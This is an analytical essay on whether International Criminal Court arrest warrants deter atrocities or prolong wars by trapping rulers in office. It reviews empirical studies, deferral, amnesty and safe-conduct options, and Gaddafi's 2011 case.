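After the first massacre, exile is worth 0.26 to the leader whether or not he orders another. The threat of prosecution therefore no longer deters him from further massacres, and it makes him more willing to fight on, as in the earlier example.

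The reversal is probably less complete in practice. A country might shelter a man responsible for 2,000 deaths but not one responsible for 200,000, and prosecutors with small budgets tend to pursue the worst offenders. A ruler who has already killed can therefore still make his position worse by killing more. Deterrence may also be weak before the first crime, because it requires a ruler to worry about his retirement, and many dictators don't expect to retire.

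### Mass killings since 1998

Krcmaric's *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) reports that leaders since 1998 have been more than six times less likely to begin mass killings than earlier leaders. His 2015 dissertation put the figure at about five.

This is weaker evidence than his result on exile, which compared culpable leaders with others in the same years. The threat of prosecution was meant to deter every leader, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. The end of the Cold War had also stopped the superpowers from arming many governments against insurgents, and the UN was sending out more peacekeepers. These changes could also have reduced mass killing, so the threat of prosecution could explain most of the drop or very little of it.

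Krcmaric's case study of deterrence is Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled Burkina Faso since 1987. In October 2014 he tried to change the constitution so he could run again, and protesters burned down the parliament. Security forces shot at the crowds and about two dozen people died, but Compaoré did not order large-scale killing. He resigned the next day and fled with French help to Côte d'Ivoire, an ICC member.

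He behaved as the theory predicts a ruler will if he wants to keep the option of exile. But he may have had no choice, since the crowds were very large and he could not be sure that the army would fire on them. Before 1998, when by Krcmaric's account exile was safe for any ruler, he also governed for eleven years without carrying out mass killings at home, so it's hard to credit his later restraint to the threat of prosecution.

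### Governments that joined the court

In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) compared countries as well as periods. They studied 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and the rebel groups active in them, from 1989 to 2011. For each year, they counted the civilians that government forces or rebels intentionally killed. They controlled for whether a civil war was under way, the type of government, and killings by the other side.

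They tested whether civilian deaths changed after a state ratified the Rome Statute, after the court's prosecutor took more actions (opening preliminary examinations or investigations, or announcing warrants), or after a state strengthened its own laws against international crimes. The table shows how many civilians they estimate would die after each change for every 100 who would have died without it.

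| Change | Killed by governments | Killed by rebels (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The state ratifies the Rome Statute | 53 | 171 (109 to 267) |
| One more ICC action a year, averaged over three years | 57 | 89 (80 to 100) |
| National law improves by one step on a four-point scale | 61 | 93 (69 to 126) |

The rebel figures are converted from coefficients in a correction that Jo and Simmons (2017) published under the same title after Michael Broache, another scholar of the court, found duplicate observations in their data. Jo and Simmons had first estimated that an extra ICC action reduced 100 killings by rebels to 83, and found that ratification made no difference to rebels. The correction did not affect the results for governments.

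A government's ratification of the court's treaty is unlikely to have made rebels kill 71% more civilians. Governments that face especially brutal rebels may join the court to have them prosecuted. The result for governments is open to the same doubt, because those that already meant to behave better may have been more likely to join. Jo and Simmons matched ratifying states with similar states that had not ratified and got much the same results, though they acknowledge that matching cannot correct for differences they did not measure.

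The estimate for ICC actions has a different weakness. The count of actions seems to cover the prosecutor's work everywhere, so it rises for all countries at once, and its effect is hard to separate from whatever else changed in the 2000s. Jo and Simmons added controls for time to address this. They also point out that battle deaths showed no particular trend over the period, but that doesn't rule out a trend in deliberate killings of civilians.

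They think governments fear losing aid and support at home as well as facing trial. Foreign aid alone was not systematically linked to less killing, but among governments that had ratified, those that received more aid killed fewer civilians. Exile plays only a small part in this account. If governments hold back mainly because donors might cut them off, the court could deter atrocities without trapping guilty rulers in office, and letting one of them leave safely would weaken deterrence less than Krcmaric fears.

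Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, finds that countries whose nationals had received more and longer sentences from international courts had less atrocity-level violence over time. He attributes this mostly to courts teaching people that such acts are wrong, rather than to fear of punishment. But sentences usually come after the convicted men have lost their wars, so the violence might have fallen anyway.

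### Libya, Congo and Kenya

Studies of single conflicts can follow violence more closely. Courtney Hillebrecht studied daily violence against civilians in Libya in 2011, accounting for how hard the government, the rebels and NATO were fighting. Prorok reports in Just Security that violence fell significantly after ICC steps such as press releases, the opening of an investigation and the request for warrants.

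Jo and Simmons, by contrast, name Libya and Sudan as places where the court's charges had little effect. Both findings could be true, because a lull of a few days after an announcement would show up in Hillebrecht's daily data but hardly change a yearly total. Even with her controls, Gaddafi's commanders may have been reacting to threats and bombing by foreign governments, which came during the same crisis as the ICC announcements.

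If the lull was real, it doesn't fit a simple version of the reversal, because Gaddafi's forces had already killed many civilians and he fought on until his death. The lull may have come from people below him, since an officer who has not yet ordered a massacre has a reason to avoid one even when his president has nothing left to protect.

Scholars disagree about how the M23 rebels in eastern Congo behaved after the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese rebel leader, in 2012. Jo and Simmons cite reports that the group promised to respect the laws of war and seems to have committed fewer crimes. Dancy cites a study by Broache which found that child recruitment and atrocities increased around the time of the conviction, and that violence declined when Bosco Ntaganda surrendered the following year. The M23's internal split and its defeat soon afterward could also explain that decline.

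The evidence from Kenya seems more favorable to the court. According to research that Dancy reviews, joining the ICC had little visible effect on how Kenya's security forces behaved, but killings and violent repression declined after the court opened an investigation and began proceedings. James Meernik, however, found that governments' lethal repression of human rights protests increased over time in several countries under ICC investigation.

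There is also some direct evidence that powerful people take the court into account. Dancy gives two examples. In 2002 the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called ninety commanders together to warn them that the ICC might prosecute them. In 2019 Israel's foreign minister confirmed that Netanyahu had put off demolishing a Bedouin village, Khan al-Ahmar, for fear of provoking the ICC's prosecutor. The second is a rare case of a serving national leader holding back from a specific act because of the court, though the act was a demolition rather than a massacre.

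### Whether rulers or rebels are deterred

Jacqueline McAllister's 2023 study of African civil wars reverses Jo and Simmons's ranking. She found that the ICC had failed to deter government forces, but that rebels killed fewer civilians as the court took more action against suspects. She thinks this is because the court can take custody of rebels more easily and had taken most of its actions in these wars against them. She found no sign that the court had made either side kill more.

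The difference may come partly from the samples. Jo and Simmons included many countries at peace, where joining the court could coincide with better government in general. McAllister studied places at war, which are closer to the situation of a ruler with rebels outside his capital.

If she is right, the case for threatening rulers is weaker than an average across all armed groups suggests. Pursuing rebel commanders would save most of the lives, while threatening presidents causes the longer wars that Krcmaric describes. A prosecutor could then get much of the benefit without charging a ruler, although a court that prosecuted only rebels would help governments that also commit atrocities.

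Her earlier work on the Yugoslav tribunal gives another reason to doubt that the threat of prosecution will deter most dictators. *Deterring Wartime Atrocities* (McAllister 2020) concludes that a wartime tribunal is most likely to deter an armed group when prosecutors have the support they need, the group is centralized, and it relies on liberal constituencies. A dictator's army may well be centralized, but he seldom depends on liberal supporters who would abandon him for committing atrocities.

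Deterrence may also vary by crime. Michael Broache and Juhi Kore (2023) studied sexual violence by government forces in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2018. They found that the court's jurisdiction made no difference to the level of sexual violence, and that its interventions were associated with more of it. Dancy notes that they offer no overarching theory of why an intervention would have that effect. The court may enter conflicts where such violence is already getting worse, and investigators and journalists may then uncover more of it. Either way, the results don't support the idea that the court has reduced sexual violence.

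### Weighing lives on both sides

To judge whether the threat of prosecution saves lives overall, one would need to know how many people it saves from massacre and how many die because it prolongs wars.

Suppose twelve rulers would each kill 20,000 civilians in a 60-month civil war if they had no fear of prosecution. The threat of prosecution deters some of them, and their wars last as long as before because exile is still open to them. For the others, the chance of the war ending at any moment is a third lower, so their wars last 90 months. That reduction is roughly what Krcmaric's figures imply after allowing for the gap that already existed before 1998. The table shows net lives saved, and a minus sign means that more people die with the threat than without it.

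| Rulers deterred | 100 deaths in each extra month | 300 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | −13,000 | −79,000 | −310,000 |
| 3 of 12 | +33,000 | −21,000 | −210,000 |
| 10 of 12 | +194,000 | +182,000 | +140,000 |

In the last row, which matches Krcmaric's sixfold drop in mass killing, the threat of prosecution saves lives however deadly the extra months are. If it deters only one ruler in twelve, it causes more deaths than it prevents in every column. Most of the disagreement about whether international justice does more good than harm is therefore about how much of the drop in mass killing since 1998 it caused.

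Researchers have only poor estimates of the first two quantities, deterrence and the effect on the length of wars. On deterrence, Krcmaric compares periods while Jo and Simmons compare states. These comparisons measure different things, and their results conflict with McAllister's on governments. On the length of wars, Krcmaric's figures are too imprecise to rule out no effect, and Prorok finds an effect only where leaders have little to fear at home. None of these studies estimates how many people die in the added months. The number of deaths in an average month of war is a poor substitute, because the added months come at the end, when a war may have faded into occasional raids or become a siege of the capital.

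Averages also don't show how unevenly atrocities occur. Excluding Rwanda in 1994, governments in Jo and Simmons's data deliberately killed an average of 34 civilians per country each year, or about 79,000 people across 101 countries over 23 years. For Rwanda in 1994 alone, they use a figure of 500,000. If the threat of prosecution prevented one genocide of that size, it could outweigh the harm of prolonging many wars, but such events are so rare that no statistical study can show whether it has.

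Dancy thinks it is hard to say yet whether the net effect of international courts is positive or negative. In *Consequences of the Threat of Prosecution*, Leader (2021) argues that governments should keep the deterrent and develop other conflict-prevention policies for the longer wars. Her advice makes sense if the deterrent is real and those policies can work, but she doesn't say what they would be.

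Judges issue a warrant against a ruler after the crimes, when he has less to lose, so most of its deterrent effect is on rulers elsewhere. But if the warrant prolongs the war, the people of his own country suffer for it. No study has measured how much one more warrant adds to other rulers' existing fear of prosecution.

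## Whether a warrant can be suspended or bargained away

A warrant would do less to prolong a war if it could be lifted as part of a deal, because the ruler could again go safely into exile and would have more reason to leave. Lawyers and mediators have proposed several ways to lift one. A ruler considering them has to ask who could later reverse the arrangement, because he will need it for the rest of his life.

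### A deferral by the Security Council

The Security Council can halt a case for twelve months under Article 16 only by passing a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. It can renew the deferral any number of times by the same process. Each resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

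The Council has never deferred a case against a named suspect. It did not answer the African Union's requests to defer the case against Bashir (Gaeta, 2026, *Arrest Warrants and Peace Processes*). In November 2013, a resolution to defer the cases against Kenyatta and Ruto failed without a veto, with seven votes in favor and eight abstentions. The Council has used Article 16 only for peacekeepers from countries outside the court. It granted that deferral in 2002, at the insistence of the United States, and renewed it once. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not find the votes for another renewal and dropped its request.

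A deferral lapses unless the Council votes to renew it. Any permanent member can therefore end it by vetoing the renewal, and a ruler's ally on the Council cannot keep it in place alone.

In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia declared that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to News' *UN defends International Criminal Court as ‘crucial’ for international justice* (2026). Their agreement makes a deferral for Putin somewhat easier to imagine, but Britain and France belong to the court, and either could veto a deferral. The declaration is not binding and leaves his warrant in force, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin* points out.

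Yearly renewal does help the governments that want a ruler gone, because they could let the deferral lapse if he broke a promise to stay out of politics. But he would worry about giving them that hold over him.

### The prosecutor's discretion

Article 53 of the Rome Statute lets the ICC prosecutor decline to act when an investigation or prosecution would not serve "the interests of justice", a phrase the statute does not define. The Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy Paper on the Interests of Justice* (2007) interprets the phrase narrowly. It adopts a presumption in favor of prosecution and leaves the interests of peace to other institutions. It gives a terminally ill defendant as an example of someone the prosecutor might not pursue. By then the prosecutor had never dropped a case on this ground, and he wanted Joseph Kony's warrants to stay in force during the Juba talks.

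Some scholars want a broader reading of "interests of justice". Priscilla Hayner argued that prosecutors should consider how a case would affect peace negotiations, according to Justice in Conflict's *Is the ICC Reconsidering its Policy on the "Interests of Justice"?* (2016). Dias and Akande propose something similar, and acknowledge that the prosecutor's office would first have to revise its policy papers. The treaty seems to allow this, since it requires a prosecutor deciding whether to bring a case to take "all the circumstances" into account.

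Even a sympathetic prosecutor could promise a ruler little. The judges can review a decision not to proceed that rests only on the interests of justice, and if they do, it takes effect only with their approval. Once they have issued a warrant, the prosecutor cannot withdraw it without them. Prosecutors can also reconsider a decision when new facts emerge, and they serve for nine years, so a ruler who retired at 60 might have to worry about two or three later prosecutors. Prosecutors' discretion is probably most useful before they request a warrant, when they can still choose whom to pursue and when.

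### A trial at home

A genuine trial in a national court comes closest to a permanent release from a warrant. Once that trial reaches a verdict, Article 20 of the International Criminal Court's treaty bars the court from trying the suspect for the same conduct. A suspect or his government can ask the court's judges to leave a case to the national authorities, but each can normally ask only once, and the warrant remains valid in the meantime. If the judges agree, the prosecutor can later ask them to review that decision in light of new facts.

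The punishment need not be severe. Colombia's peace agreement offered very lenient sentences to defendants who admitted their crimes, and the ICC accepted the arrangement and charged nobody, as Just Security's *Pursuing Truth, Not Peace* describes. But no Colombian president was under a warrant, and nobody knows whether ICC judges would accept the same sentence for a ruler whose arrest they had already ordered.

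A ruler who still controls his country's courts will find it hard to convince the ICC that a trial there is genuine, and one who has lost control of them risks punishment by the people he feared in the first place. In 2013 ICC judges left the case of Abdullah al-Senussi, Libya's former intelligence chief, to the Libyan courts, and two years later a court in Tripoli sentenced him to death, a penalty the ICC cannot impose.

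### Amnesties and the Ukraine peace plan

A national amnesty can protect a former ruler from domestic punishment as long as his successors keep it, but it does not bind the ICC or other countries' courts.

In November 2025 an American draft of a peace plan for Ukraine offered all parties "full amnesty for their actions during the war" and required them to agree not to make claims or consider complaints in future (point 26 in Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan*, 2025). Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, wrote the draft after consulting a Russian envoy, Kirill Dmitriev.

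The ICC's two deputy prosecutors, Mame Mandiaye Niang and Nazhat Shameem Khan, were in charge of investigations while the chief prosecutor was on leave. They responded on 5 December that the warrants for Putin and five other Russians would stand even if the talks produced a blanket amnesty, and that only a Security Council resolution could suspend them, according to AsiaOne. Niang added that the court's statute "does not give weight to some of those political arrangements".

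Their answer depends on who would have signed the deal. Ukraine has belonged to the court since January 2025, but Russia and the United States are not members. Ukraine could not have released the other 124 members from their duty to arrest Putin, and promising to ignore the warrants would have broken its own duty to cooperate.

The clause soon disappeared anyway. Ukraine's deputy foreign minister said negotiators had reworked it to take account of war victims' complaints (Bereziuk, *In the peace plan, the amnesty point was reworked*). A revised draft in December left it out, according to *US revised 27-point peace plan drops ban on Ukraine’s Nato membership* (Aris, 2025). The plan Zelensky described to journalists on 24 December contained no amnesty either, according to the point-by-point account in *Zelensky Reveals New 20-Point Plan to End Ukraine War* (The Moscow Times, 2025). Ukraine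 had strong reasons to oppose the clause whether or not it bound the ICC, so its removal doesn't show that the negotiators thought it worthless to Putin.

### Whether Putin could attend peace talks in a member state

A wanted ruler may need protection while still in power so that he can travel to negotiate. In August 2025 Switzerland's foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said his country was prepared to give Putin "immunity" if he came for peace talks.

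The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Arrest Warrants by International Criminal Tribunals and Peace Negotiations* (2026) made a more cautious proposal in March. Under it, the ICC itself would suspend a warrant or recognize a promise of safe conduct, for a limited time and only for genuine peace talks. The ministry opposed letting member states ignore warrants on their own. But it pointed out that if every country joined the court, as the court's supporters hope, no country could host talks with a wanted leader.

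A member state considering hosting talks with Putin asked the court what it could lawfully do. The public version of the judges' answer does not name the state, but Swissinfo's *ICC ruling limits Switzerland over Putin arrest warrant* cites research by SRF, a Swiss broadcaster, that identified it as Switzerland.

The judges ruled on 9 June 2026 that peace talks alone do not suspend a member's duty to arrest. A state that foresees a conflict with that duty must consult the court promptly and cannot decide on its own not to execute the warrant. *Ucraina, la Corte penale internazionale «autorizza» Putin a viaggiare* (Scavo, 2026) reports that the judges called Article 16 the only way under the treaty to suspend the court's proceedings. They added that a Security Council deferral would also suspend pending requests for arrest, which Article 16 does not mention. The ruling appears to reject the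 Swiss idea that the court itself could grant a suspension.

The judges left open one other possible exception, for a peace conference that the United Nations formally convenes under its Charter. If a wanted head of state or government attends in his official capacity, the court may take into account any Charter duties that conflict with the host's duty to arrest him. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties when a state's obligations conflict.

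Maia (2026), in *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?*, reads the decision as creating no exception to the duty to arrest, although Scavo's headline describes the court as "authorizing" Putin to travel. On her account, the judges would consider the Charter only when assessing whether the host had failed in its duties. A ruler who accepted an invitation would therefore be relying on his host's legal defense, which might fail. Rachidi, in *La orden de arresto de la CPI dificulta que la UE acoja*, reports that a spokeswoman for the court would say only that the answer depends on the circumstances of each case.

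It is also unclear which UN conferences would qualify. If the Security Council has to convene one, any permanent member can veto it, as with a deferral. The General Assembly has no vetoes and often convenes conferences, but most of its resolutions are recommendations, so a host country might struggle to identify a binding duty that conflicts with the arrest.

Laurent Goetschel, who directs the peace research institute swisspeace, told Swissinfo that the decision limits Switzerland's options. He argued that parties who risk arrest will be reluctant to negotiate, and that the court's position may "not necessarily be the best solution" for peace. He added that talks rarely begin with heads of state, and that lower-ranking officials can still meet.

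His criticism is strongest where the talks need a host that both sides trust and only members of the court qualify. In other cases the leaders can meet in a non-member country, such as Turkey, Saudi Arabia or the United States. Gaeta objects that this reinforces the impression that the court obstructs peace, and that a wanted leader might have to pass through member states on the way. *Did the International Criminal Court Just Ease Restrictions on Putin?* (2026), a commentary in The Moscow Times, defends the ruling as a narrow compromise but concedes that many people will see any easing of restrictions on Putin's travel as a step toward impunity.

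The UN opening would help a ruler negotiate his departure, but it would not protect him afterward. It applies to a serving head of state or government, so he would lose it by resigning, even under a deal he signed at the conference. The new special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine has a similar rule, which in effect gives a head of state, head of government or foreign minister immunity only while in office. Such rules make talks easier, but they also give a leader another reason to stay in office.

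### Refuge outside the court

A ruler can move to a state outside the ICC without a Security Council vote or the prosecutor's consent, but that state may later join the court. Armenia, a treaty ally of Russia, joined in 2024 and would then have been obliged to arrest a former ruler living in Yerevan under an ICC warrant. A state that leaves the court remains bound for a year after giving notice. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso gave notice in June 2026, according to PGA's *International Justice Campaign Update* (2026).

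Some members have ignored warrants too. The court found that Mongolia and Tajikistan should have arrested Putin when he visited, and that Hungary should have arrested Netanyahu. The Moscow Times commentary notes that the court's oversight body had not condemned any of them, even symbolically. The Insider's *ICC members obliged to arrest Putin* reports that Kevin Jon Heller, an adviser to the ICC prosecutor, considers it extremely difficult to hold such states accountable.

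These cases are little evidence that a ruler could safely retire in a member state. All three countries were receiving a serving leader for a short visit, and arresting him would have caused a crisis with his government. A former ruler would stay for years, and his own government may ask for his surrender.

### Warrants kept secret

The court sometimes seals a warrant so that the suspect will keep traveling and police can arrest him. Secrecy could also reduce the harm to peace talks, since a suspect who doesn't know about the warrant may still accept exile.

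Suppose ten rulers are considering exile and know that the court has issued warrants for two of them. If the warrants are public, those two fight on when their chance of winning is above 26%, as in the earlier example, and the other eight fight on when theirs is above 48%. If the warrants are secret, each of the ten may think he has a 20% chance of being one of the two. Each is then 84% sure that exile is safe and fights on when his chance of winning is above about 44%.

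The average threshold is the same in both cases. Secrecy makes the two wanted rulers more willing to leave and the other eight slightly less willing. Secrecy could still shorten wars if the two wanted rulers are the ones losing, but each arrest of an exile on a secret warrant would make other rulers more suspicious. A secret warrant also cannot isolate a ruler or lead his officers to desert.

In March 2003, judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone approved charges against Charles Taylor and kept them sealed. The prosecutor revealed them on 4 June, while Taylor was in Ghana for talks on ending Liberia's war. Ghana did not arrest him, and he flew home that day. He still accepted exile two months later, but a more cautious ruler might never have attended peace talks abroad again.

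### How long the protection would have to last

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a retirement. The table applies invented yearly risks to the earlier example, in which safe exile is worth 0.5 to the ruler and a trial 0.1. The last column assumes he expects to live another twenty years.

| Chance each year that his protection fails | Still safe after 10 years | Still safe after 20 years | He fights on if his chance of winning is above |
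|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 43% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 32% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 15% |

To be 95% sure of twenty safe years, he would need the yearly risk of arrest to be about one in 400. The table makes exile look somewhat worse than it is, because it treats an arrest in the nineteenth year the same as one in the first. An 80-year-old ruler also needs fewer years of protection than a 50-year-old.

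A deferral that needs a new vote every year could easily carry a 10% risk of lapsing. If it lapsed, the ruler's host might still refuse to hand him over, but the ruler would be relying on the host alone. A prosecutor's decision to drop the case might last longer, though nobody can guarantee what the next prosecutor will do. A genuine verdict at home could permanently protect him from an ICC trial for the same crimes, but he would have to risk conviction in his successors' courts to get it.

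The court's own future is also uncertain, which may encourage some rulers to try to outlast it. After the American sanctions of October 2026, companies in the United States have until about April 2027 to end their dealings with the court, according to Infokava, and the court's most urgent problem is finding banks that will handle its money. National courts might still pursue a ruler who outlasted it.

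For most rulers, then, refuge with a friendly government outside the court is the only one of these protections that could plausibly last for decades, and even that depends on the government staying in power and staying friendly. A ruler who has such a refuge gains little from a deferral or an amnesty abroad. A ruler without one would be giving up his army for promises that other people can withdraw within a year or two.

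## Gaddafi in 2011 and Bashir from 2009 to 2019

Sudan's Omar al-Bashir and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi were the first two rulers to face ICC warrants while in power. If a warrant makes a ruler fight on, Gaddafi's should have led him to refuse an exile he would otherwise have accepted. Bashir was in no danger of losing a war, so his warrant should have kept him in office after he would otherwise have retired.

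Nobody can observe either of those alternatives. But if the court mattered to these men, we would expect their refusals to begin or harden after it got involved, and their envoys to ask for protection from the court, as Joseph Kony's did at Juba.

### Libya from February to October 2011

The Libyan uprising began in mid-February, after the authorities arrested Fathi Terbil, a lawyer for the families of about 1,200 prisoners whom guards had killed at Abu Salim prison in 1996. Security forces fired on protesters in Benghazi, and within days the uprising had become an armed revolt with a political leadership, the National Transitional Council (NTC). Most of the chronology below comes from Mark Kersten's *Justice in Conflict* (2014), which draws on about eighty interviews in Libya, in Uganda and at the ICC.

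| Date in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20–22 February | Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam promises to fight to the last bullet; Gaddafi says he will die in Libya as a martyr |
| 26 February | The Security Council adopts Resolution 1970, which refers Libya to the ICC |
| Early March | The ICC prosecutor opens an investigation; the NTC refuses to negotiate with Gaddafi about anything but his departure |
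| 17–19 March | Resolution 1973 authorizes force to protect civilians, and Western forces start bombing |
| 10–11 April | Gaddafi accepts an African Union plan for a ceasefire and talks; the rebels reject it because he would stay |
| 16 May | The prosecutor requests warrants |
| End of May | South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, reports after meeting Gaddafi that he will not leave |
| 27 June | Judges issue warrants for Gaddafi, Saif and the intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi |
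| July | France and the NTC's chairman suggest that Gaddafi could stay in Libya if he gave up power |
| 21 August | Tripoli falls to the rebels |
| 20 October | Rebels capture Gaddafi in Sirte and kill him |

The charges were crimes against humanity, for attacks on civilians in Tripoli, Benghazi, Misrata and other places, according to Human Rights Watch (2011).

Besides referring Libya to the court, Resolution 1970 imposed a travel ban, an asset freeze and an arms embargo, as Simanowitz (2011) noted in *The Gaddafi regime's "last stand" mentality*. Travel bans and asset freezes also make exile less attractive, so if Gaddafi became less willing to leave after 26 February, the referral would be only one of several possible reasons.

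### Sands and Diehl on why he dug in

Philippe Sands, a British international lawyer, thought the Security Council had made an early, orderly departure by Gaddafi less likely by starting a criminal investigation before it authorized force. In *The ICC arrest warrants will make Colonel Gaddafi dig in his heels* (2011), republished by Equipo Nizkor, he expected warrants to leave Gaddafi fewer places of refuge.

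Jackson Diehl, a Washington Post columnist, went further in *After the dictators fall* (Bangor Daily News, 2011). He blamed the prosecution for much of the war's length, because a ruler who surrendered would now go to a cell in The Hague instead of a comfortable exile. He thought the Security Council could perhaps offer to suspend the case if Gaddafi stepped down. According to The Week's *The Gadhafi arrest warrant*, some commentators hoped the warrant would serve as a bargaining chip in this way.

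Sands's article appeared on 5 May and Diehl's column in June, some weeks before the judges issued the warrant. Both men were describing the effect of the referral and of an expected warrant.

Even if Gaddafi would have gone into exile on 27 June had the judges refused to issue the warrant, it prolonged his fight by less than four months, because he died 115 days later. The referral came 236 days before his death, so it could in principle account for almost the whole war.

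Diehl contrasted Libya with Syria, where no one was rushing to involve the ICC and Bashar al-Assad might therefore still be able to go into exile. The court never gained jurisdiction over Syria as a whole, because Russia and China vetoed a referral in 2014, and Assad fought on until December 2024. The comparison doesn't refute Diehl, because Russia was helping Assad while NATO was bombing Gaddafi, but keeping the court out was not enough to make Assad leave.

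### Whether Gaddafi refused before the court was involved

Kersten found no evidence that the court changed Gaddafi's attitude toward leaving or negotiating. On 22 February, four days before the referral and four months before the warrant, Gaddafi vowed to die in Libya. He said much the same in April, May and June. If his position changed at all, he became more willing to talk. In June the African Union reported that he had agreed not to take part in any negotiations, and in August, with rebels attacking Tripoli, his spokesman offered to discuss a transfer of power.

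Early refusals to step down are weaker evidence than they seem, because rulers in trouble usually promise to stay. Charles Taylor declared in 2003 that he would stay and fight the rebels, then left once Nigeria offered him asylum, according to *The Role of the International Criminal Court in Peace Processes* (2006) by International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts and advises governments.

Gaddafi also had a good chance of winning in the first weeks. By mid-March his forces were closing in on Benghazi, and he would probably have refused exile then whether or not the court was involved. His response to the idea of exile could help show the court's effect only after NATO's intervention turned the war against him, and by then the referral was already three weeks old.

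Gaddafi had reason to fear foreign courts well before 2011. A French judge had tried to prosecute him over the 1989 bombing of a French airliner, but France's highest court stopped the case in 2001 because he was a serving head of state. He would have lost that protection if he stepped down. Lindsey Hilsum, a Channel 4 journalist, reported that some years before the uprising he had tried, with little success, to persuade African leaders to withdraw from the Rome Statute. So the general threat of prosecution may already have influenced his refusal to step down in February 2011, when the court had not yet issued a warrant for him.

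Kersten's better argument is that Gaddafi, unlike Kony, never made an end to the ICC's case a condition for talks. Saif did mention the case in July, when he claimed that foreign governments were secretly offering to "take care of the court" if the regime accepted a deal. He dismissed both the offer and the court. If the offer was real, it gave the regime some hope that the case would go away, and the regime still did not settle.

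The best evidence for Sands's view comes from Mansour Dhao, Gaddafi's chief of security, who was with him in his last days. Dhao recalled Gaddafi pacing a small room and saying that the ICC wanted him, that no country would accept him, and that he would rather die at Libyan hands.

But Dhao was describing the period after Tripoli had fallen, and he is a single witness. Gaddafi gave a different account in his will, where he claimed to have turned down many offers of a safe life out of duty and honor. He had an obvious reason to present a lack of options as a choice, so the will is not decisive either.

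### What staying to the end implies

The earlier formula for a ruler's choice makes the disagreement between Sands and Kersten more precise. Suppose that by September Gaddafi gave himself a 5% chance of winning, and that he valued the other outcomes as in the earlier example, with defeat at home worth 0, a trial abroad 0.1 and safe exile 0.5. Fighting on was then worth 0.05 to him, so he should have preferred even a certain trial. If he still had a way out, the fact that he fought on means that at least one of these values was wrong for him.

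Gaddafi may have placed some value on dying in Libya. If so, a warrant that cut his confidence in exile from 95% to 40% would change his choice only if he valued such a death at between about 0.22 and 0.45. Below that range he would leave even with the warrant, and above it he would stay even without one. By Kersten's account, he was above it. Kersten cites Alison Pargeter, a writer on Libya, who thought Gaddafi saw himself as the embodiment of the country and would never have given up power.

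He may instead have dreaded a trial more than death. If he valued a trial at −0.3, exile would have been worth 0.46 to him without the warrant, when it was 95% safe, but only 0.02 with the warrant, when it was 40% safe. The warrant would then have changed his decision from leaving to staying, as Sands's argument requires.

Gaddafi's public statements fit the first possibility, and Dhao's testimony fits the second a little better. Gaddafi could have had both motives, and it's hard to see what evidence could now separate them.

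### The offers of sanctuary

Kersten lists seven countries that reportedly offered Gaddafi a home: Uganda, Chad, Malawi, Venezuela, Zimbabwe, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Little is known about the terms of most of these offers. Uganda's was unusually public. At the end of March, a government spokesman said Gaddafi was welcome to retire there and that Uganda had "soft spots for asylum-seekers", quoted in Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume*.

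Some of the governments that had voted to refer Libya to the ICC were also looking for a country that would take Gaddafi. The United States and the African Union both quietly searched for one in the spring of 2011. The NTC's foreign minister, Ali al-Issawi, said that Gaddafi could avoid death by going to a country that had not joined the court, and that the NTC would not object.

The court did narrow these options. Uganda, Chad, Malawi and Venezuela were members, so from 27 June they would have had a duty to arrest him. By July, NATO governments were reportedly prepared to accept exile in a non-member such as Belarus or Zimbabwe. Libyan sources also named Belarus, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Warrants for Gaddafi and son* (2011).

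Gaddafi had reason to doubt that the non-members would protect him. Qatar was taking part in the military campaign against him. Saudi officials had accused his government of plotting to assassinate Abdullah, who was now king. Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe was 87, and his own army would remove him six years later. If Gaddafi had wanted to leave in July, the warrant would have ruled out more than half of the offers and left him with only these hosts.

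Hilsum pointed out at the time that a warrant did not necessarily rule out exile, since Kenya and Djibouti had recently received Bashir even though both were members of the court. But Bashir was a serving president making short visits, while Gaddafi needed somewhere to live permanently.

In July, officials also discussed letting Gaddafi retire inside Libya, though the ICC insisted on his arrest. France's foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said that Gaddafi could stay if he clearly left politics. The NTC's chairman, Mustafa Abdul Jalil, suggested that he live under international supervision at a place chosen by the NTC.

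Gaddafi would have had to trust the rebels to keep such a bargain. An NTC spokesman had said in March that even if Gaddafi left the country, they would go after him and bring him to justice. He would have had the same reason to distrust them if the ICC had never opened a case.

The African Union asked the Security Council in July to defer the case. The Council had mentioned Article 16, which allows deferrals, in Resolution 1970 to reassure states worried that the court might obstruct a settlement, but Kersten found no sign that it considered using the power. He also notes that a ruler who needs a deferral renewed every year has a reason to keep enough armed men to cause trouble if the Council refuses.

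Gaddafi's relatives who were not under ICC warrants provide a rough comparison. His wife, his daughter and two of his sons crossed into Algeria at the end of August, and another son reached Niger in September, which shows that people close to him could still get out after Tripoli fell. But two other sons whom the court had not charged, Mutassim and Khamis, fought until they were killed.

In October the ICC prosecutor said that Saif had contacted the court through intermediaries about surrendering, and that mercenaries were offering to move him to a country that had not joined the court. Saif later denied any contact. Rebels from the town of Zintan caught him in November as he tried to leave Libya. He never stood trial in The Hague, and the warrant was still in force when he was killed in Libya years later, according to *Gaddafi’s death, the last nail in an ICC coffin*.

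### How the court affected the rebels

Kersten thinks the referral and the warrants strengthened the rebels' refusal to negotiate, because they could now treat Gaddafi as a criminal on the run. Libyans he interviewed remembered the court's involvement as proof that the world was on their side. If he is right, the ICC may have discouraged a settlement without influencing Gaddafi himself.

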